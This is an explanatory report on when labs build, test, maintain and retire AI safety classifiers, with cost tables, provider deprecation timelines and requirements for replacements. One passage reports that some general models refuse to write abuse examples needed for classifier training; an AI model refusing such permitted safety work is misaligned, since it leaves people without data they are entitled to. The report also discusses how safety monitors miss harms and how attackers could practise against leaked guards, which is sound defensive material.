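Some labelling mistakes are systematic. In another study that Kath and colleagues review, Flan-T5 and OPT-IML labelled too few posts as abusive, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 Chat labelled too many. These tendencies persisted across datasets and prompts. Taking a vote among several models won't remove a bias that most of them share. The models in that study are old, but the wide differences in strictness between recent versions of Claude suggest that the problem remains. An operator who adds labels from a new model version to a training set labelled by an old one could train the classifier on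 two incompatible standards.

Training examples written by general models can have gaps as well, because some models refuse to write certain kinds of abuse. Others tone down the toxic language when they explain why a post is harmful, which removes words that a classifier needs to learn. More synthetic data can also make a classifier worse. This happened to OpenAI's 2022 classifier when the company added twice as many noisy machine-written examples as it had good labelled ones.

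If the same teacher labels both the training and test data, as happened with Reflection AI's probe, mistakes the classifier copies from the teacher count as correct answers. The fixed reference set therefore needs labels from people, even if a general model labels everything else.

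## When should a lab build a safety classifier, and when should it retire one?

A lab that needs to detect a kind of harm should first give its written policy to a general model and test that model on messages from the lab's own service. Training a specialized classifier makes sense only if this baseline falls short in a way that training would fix. The lab should repeat the comparison later to decide whether to retire the classifier. But an old classifier may still be the best detector of a harm too rare to affect its average score.

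### Test a prompted general model first

For the baseline test, the lab samples recent traffic and has people label it under the policy it plans to enforce. It uses part of the sample to choose the prompt's wording and keeps the rest for the comparison. If the lab later trains a guard, it can reuse the labels and test set. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, describes prompted classifiers as relatively simple to set up and customize.

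A published benchmark can't replace this test, because the same guard can score very differently on two benchmarks. Waibl and colleagues also advise operators to re-evaluate systems under their own constraints instead of relying on a fixed ranking.

The lab must also decide how many false alarms it can accept, which depends on what happens to a flagged message. If a service handles 100 million messages a year, nearly all of them harmless, and its reviewers can clear 100,000 false alarms in that time, it can accept a false-positive rate of about 0.1%. The lab sets every candidate's threshold to stay within that limit and then compares recall.

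### Reasons to build

The most obvious reason to build a safety classifier is that it has higher recall than a general model at the permitted false-positive rate. The gap has to be larger than chance would produce and last until launch. General models may catch up during development, so the lab should rerun the baseline just before launch against the latest general model. It should also test ready-made open guards, because one may be good enough.

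Speed can justify a specialized model even if its recall is no higher than a general model's. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a custom-trained classifier can check a chatbot's reply while the chatbot is still writing it, and stop the reply partway. OpenAI warns that its built-in moderation scores for a streamed reply arrive only after the whole reply is available. By then, a user may have read a dangerous answer. An online forum that can hold a post for two seconds before publishing it doesn't have this problem.

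Privacy alone is a weak reason to build a specialized classifier. A hospital that won't send patients' messages to an outside provider can run an open general model on its own machines. It needs a small specialized model only if those machines can't run a general one fast enough, or if the check has to happen on a phone.

Cost depends mainly on traffic, as the worked example below shows. A lab may also want a backup that makes different errors from its main detector.

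If none of these reasons applies, the lab should use the prompted model and spend its effort on the policy and the labels.

### Keep the policy, labels and test set outside the model

The lab will eventually have to replace whatever system it chooses. Relying on one provider for everything is risky, as recent changes at OpenAI illustrate. OpenAI scheduled its stored, reusable prompts and Evals, its platform for testing models, to shut down on 30 November 2026. On 6 January 2027, it will stop the last eligible customers from starting new fine-tuning jobs on its self-serve platform. Fine-tuned models shut down with their base models, so those built on GPT-4.1 mini are due to shut down on 14 January 2027.

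A customer with its policy in a stored prompt, its tests in Evals and a guard fine-tuned from GPT-4.1 mini would lose all three within seven weeks, and couldn't train a replacement on the same platform. If it had its own copies of the policy, labels and tests, it would still have to choose a new model, but it could start testing candidates the same day.

A lab that uses a general model with instructions alone still has this problem. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, yet its schedule gives GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 three months, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027.

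Each label should record the message, the version of the policy that applied, the date and who made the decision. When a rule changes, the lab can then find the labels it affects and leave the others alone. Prompts need version numbers too. Hartmann and colleagues point out that guards such as Llama Guard let operators define harm in a prompt, but that people track prompt changes no more carefully than they tracked model changes.

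### A worked decision

Suppose a chatbot company handles 100 million messages a year, of which 0.1%, or 100,000, are harmful. It has an old classifier and is considering two replacements, a new guard and a prompted general model. All the figures are invented, though the replacements' running costs are within the range BELLS-O measured.

| | Existing classifier | New guard | Prompted general model |
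|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 92% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Harmful messages missed | 20,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 199,800 | 99,900 | 99,900 |
| Running cost per million messages | $10 | $20 | $500 |
| Running cost per year | $1,000 | $2,000 | $50,000 |
| Retraining or retesting per year | $60,000 | $200,000 | $20,000 |
| Total cost per year | $61,000 | $202,000 | $70,000 |

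The company permits a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The existing classifier can meet that limit only if its recall falls to 65%, so the company has been running it at 0.2%. The general model costs $9,000 a year more, catches 10,000 more harmful messages and halves the false positives. Based on these averages, the company should replace the existing classifier.

Choosing between the two replacements is harder. The guard would catch 2,000 more harmful messages than the general model and cost $132,000 more, or $66 for each extra catch. That would be too much to pay to catch an insult, but little to pay to catch a request that could lead to someone's death. The company should also check that the guard's lead is real, because a two-point difference in recall could easily be chance if the test contained only 500 harmful messages.

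More traffic favours the guard, because most of its cost is a fixed sum for retraining.

| Messages per year | New guard, total cost | General model, total cost | Extra harmful messages the guard catches | Extra cost per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $200,200 | $25,000 | 200 | $876 |
| 100 million | $202,000 | $70,000 | 2,000 | $66 |
| 1 billion | $220,000 | $520,000 | 20,000 | None (the guard saves $300,000) |

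With V million messages a year, the two options cost the same when:

200,000 + 20V = 20,000 + 500V

This gives V = 375, or about a million messages a day. Above that volume, the guard is both cheaper and more accurate, so the severity of the harm no longer affects the choice. Below it, the company has to decide how much it would pay to catch one more harmful message. A small service might reasonably build a guard for weapons requests and use a general model for everything else.

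The break-even point is very sensitive to two of the invented costs. Google's experiment with ads suggests that a few hundred expert labels may sometimes be enough to keep a classifier current. If that were true of the company's guard, retraining might cost $50,000 a year instead of $200,000. The break-even point would then fall to about 63 million messages a year, and the guard would be cheaper at the company's present size. But if a general model with the same accuracy cost $50 per million messages instead of $500, the break-even point would rise to 6 billion. A company should redo this calculation whenever prices change much, even if its classifier's accuracy hasn't changed.

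### When to retire a classifier

Repeated losses to the baseline are the clearest reason to retire a classifier. One loss isn't enough, because a baseline that is only equally good will win about half the time by chance. It will win three tests in a row on fresh samples only about one time in eight. A lab that tests every quarter would wait nine months for three results, which is reasonable if the gap is small. If the classifier starts to miss half the cases of a new scam, the lab should act at once.

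Unmaintained labels are another warning sign. A lab that hasn't labelled fresh messages for a year doesn't know its classifier's current error rate, even if the classifier still scores well on the old test set. Someone should either take responsibility for new labels or plan a replacement, which will also need fresh labels.

Companies often retire models because fewer people use them. Jigsaw gave lower demand as one reason for closing Perspective, and OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company's list of retired products, cites declining use for several older general models. For a classifier, a lab should measure use by the number of services or teams that rely on it, not by the number of messages it flags. Flags can fall because the classifier misses more, not because there is less to catch. The old SMS filters, for example, flagged a far smaller share of newer spam.

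### Why average scores can retire the wrong tool

In the worked example, suppose 100 of the 100,000 harmful messages ask for help with weapons, and the old classifier catches 90 of these while the general model catches 60. Those 30 extra misses lower the general model's overall recall by only 0.03 percentage points, so a lab comparing averages would still retire the old classifier. A random test sample of 2,000 harmful messages would contain about two weapons requests, too few to reveal the difference.

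The company could keep the old classifier alongside the general model, but only for weapons requests. If it still paid the full $61,000 a year, each extra weapons request caught would cost about $2,000. The general model would still handle the other categories, and the company would avoid most of the old classifier's false alarms by ignoring its results there.

To find such gaps, the lab has to collect examples of each severe harm separately instead of relying on a random sample. A few dozen examples per harm would usually reveal a gap as large as 90% versus 60%, but a 5-point gap could take several hundred. Even if a successor caught all 30 examples in a test, its true miss rate could be as high as about 10%.

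OpenAI's practice supports keeping dedicated tools for some of these harms. Its ordinary moderation model covers sexual content involving minors only in text. OpenAI tells developers not to send that model images they suspect show child sexual abuse, and offers a separate image classifier to approved organizations. It also uses a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organization, to check uploads to its products for abuse material that may be new. Most labs can't run an ordinary baseline test on such images because they can't freely collect them or send them to an outside model.

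A lab should not keep every old classifier forever, though this argument could be used to justify doing so. A neglected classifier may miss new forms of the harm it is meant to catch, and its presence makes people less likely to look for another. The lab should name the harm that the old classifier still detects better, make someone responsible for it, and repeat the test at least once a year. It should retire the old classifier once it no longer catches anything that the successor misses.

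### How to switch a classifier off

The lab should first run the old and new systems side by side, as it would before any update. The comparison should last long enough to collect examples of rare harms. If users send 100 weapons requests a year, collecting 30 takes nearly four months, even if the two systems together catch every one. Examples from outside live traffic can shorten the wait, but they may not resemble what users send.

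Operators who rent a classifier can compare it with its successor only if the provider keeps both versions available. On 28 April 2025, OpenAI gave customers six months' notice that it would retire its text-moderation models on 27 October. The successor, omni-moderation, had been available since September 2024, so customers had 13 months to compare the two.

Customers of Groq, a company that hosts open models, had much less time. Groq's *Model Deprecation* lists 28 days' notice before Llama Guard 4 replaced Llama Guard 3 in 2025, and 23 days before gpt-oss-safeguard-20b replaced Llama Guard 4 in 2026. Both changes needed careful testing. Wu and colleagues later found that Llama Guard 4 did worse than Llama Guard 3 on harmful prompts, and gpt-oss-safeguard is designed to apply a policy the customer writes.

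Before shutting down some models, Groq redirects their requests to the recommended replacement. This keeps a service running, but it would be risky for a safety classifier because the replacement may use different categories or a different output format.

The next step is to list everything the old classifier does and check that something else will do it. Microsoft deprecated Azure Content Moderator in February 2024 in favor of Azure AI Content Safety. According to Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions*, the old service's AI classifiers worked only in English and gave yes-or-no answers, while the new one supports many languages and several severity levels. But the new service has no built-in list of forbidden terms, and its standard harm classes are sexual content, violence, hate and self-harm. A site that used the old service to block swearing may therefore have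 to supply its own list, even if the new service is more accurate overall.

Customers also need time to recover their data. Content Moderator lets them export the term lists they created, but not the images they added for matching, because Microsoft stored those only in a form that can't be turned back into pictures. Anyone who hasn't kept the originals will have to find them again. Microsoft has given customers a long time to prepare, with about three years between the first notice and the planned closure on 15 March 2027. Microsoft's *Content Moderator documentation* had earlier given February 2027 as the limit.

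A lab can also close a classifier to new customers. In April 2026, Amazon's cloud business did this with the prompt safety classifier in Comprehend, its text-analysis service, and it did the same with a feature for moderating images in batches (AWS, 2026). It will continue to operate and support both for existing customers. This avoids a rushed migration, but those customers should ask whether support includes retraining.

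| Tool | Recommended successor | Notice before closure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's text-moderation | omni-moderation | 6 months |
| Azure Content Moderator | Azure AI Content Safety | About 3 years |
| Llama Guard 3 on Groq | Llama Guard 4 | 28 days |
| Llama Guard 4 on Groq | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 23 days |
| Comprehend's prompt safety classifier | Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Still open to existing customers |

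All five recommended successors are dedicated safety tools, not general models with a prompt. In *Amazon Comprehend feature availability change*, AWS tells customers who used Comprehend to detect events or topics to prompt a general model instead, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it sends those who checked prompts for safety to a dedicated filtering service. The five cases show that a retired safety classifier is often replaced by a newer one, but they are weak evidence about accuracy because there are so few and each company offers the successor it recommends.

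Before the shutdown, the lab should also save the old classifier's scores on a fixed set of messages. Hartmann and colleagues did this for Perspective as outside researchers between May and August 2026. They sent it about 6.2 million records and got scores for 5.9 million, or 95.7%. Most of the failures were in languages that Perspective doesn't support, such as Turkish and Finnish. For each record they published six scores, including toxicity, insult and threat. They also published the time of each request, because Perspective's output doesn't show which model version produced a score.

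The archive contains identifiers instead of the texts, which protects the writers and respects the original datasets' licences. Researchers have to fetch each text from its original source, and some social media posts may have disappeared. Once they have the texts, they can run a new classifier on them and see where its scores differ from Perspective's, but they can't find out how Perspective would have scored texts outside the archive.

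A lab that retires its own classifier is better off keeping the model, along with its thresholds, policy and software, so that it can restore the system if needed. It should test the restoration before the shutdown and decide in advance what would trigger it, such as a sharp rise in misses for one severe harm. Operators of open-weight classifiers can return to them even after a host drops the model. Anyone with a copy of Llama Guard 4's weights, for example, can still run it. Customers of a closed service can't go back unless the provider agrees to reopen it.

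### Ten requirements for a replacement

Hartmann and colleagues used Perspective's failures to draw up ten requirements for the tools that researchers should use instead.

| Requirement | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Record the model, data and metric behind every result, and number each version |
| Validity | Define what the tool measures and where it stops being suitable |
| Contextuality | Take account of the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation |
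| Uncertainty | Return a score that reflects how much people agree |
| Multilinguality | Test every supported language and report it separately |
| Independence | Use open-source tools that no company controls, and keep them separate from the systems they evaluate |
| Transparency | Let outsiders audit the weights, training data and labelling rules |
| Legitimacy | Define the harm together with the people it affects, and preserve their disagreements |
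| Accountability | Have independent auditors test continuously, and publish their findings and the fixes |
| Sustainability | Spread the funding, so that one funder's departure can't end the service |

Hartmann and colleagues haven't tested a system built to these ten requirements or estimated what one would cost. They say seven of them apply to any measurement tool. Contextuality is specific to abusive language, while uncertainty and legitimacy matter for harms that people define differently.

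A company's guard can't meet all ten. A lab has good reason to keep the weights of a weapons classifier secret, because attackers with a copy could practise against it without being noticed. A lab also can't evaluate its own classifier independently, though it can avoid grading the classifier with the same model that labelled the training data. But numbering each version, defining what the classifier covers and reporting results by language take little effort, and would have prevented some of the confusion that Perspective caused.

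According to Hartmann and colleagues, no available classifier is both reproducible and valid in this sense. They criticize OpenAI's moderation endpoint for offering only the name "omni-moderation-latest", because the model behind that name can change. This may be slightly unfair, since OpenAI also names a dated version, omni-moderation-2024-09-26. A user who records the dated name knows which model produced a score, but not how long that model will remain available.

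There are precedents for the harder requirements. Meta handed Dynabench, a platform for testing AI models, to the non-profit MLCommons in 2022 instead of closing it. Hartmann and colleagues ask Jigsaw to do something similar with Perspective, or at least to release its models and the instructions it gave to raters. They also acknowledge a conflict within their list, because a tool that considers who is speaking and to whom has to collect more personal data, often about the people most at risk of abuse.

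### What labs disclose about maintenance

Frontier labs have published more about building safeguards than about maintaining or retiring them. The Frontier Model Forum's report on its members' practices says safeguards can become less effective as attackers find new methods. It suggests tracking how well detection works, how sophisticated attacks are becoming and how often interventions succeed. But it doesn't give any member's retraining schedule or the results that would lead a member to replace a classifier.

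The Forum reports that when Anthropic explained the safeguards on Claude 4, it listed the operating requirements it must keep meeting for the safeguards to remain effective. This list is more useful than a single test score because it shows that the safety claim depends on continued work. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* describes a process much like the one recommended here. Meta compares a new model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, requires each model to meet accuracy benchmarks, and watches for unexpected changes after deployment. Outsiders would need the error rates, by language and type of harm, to judge how well this works.

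A lab could publish a short record for each classifier, listing its version, the harms and languages it covers, the date of its last test on fresh messages, and what would lead the lab to replace it. Publishing recall for every category would be riskier, since it would show attackers which kinds of request are most likely to get through. For the most dangerous categories, the lab could give the full results to independent auditors and publish only the test date and whether the classifier met its target.
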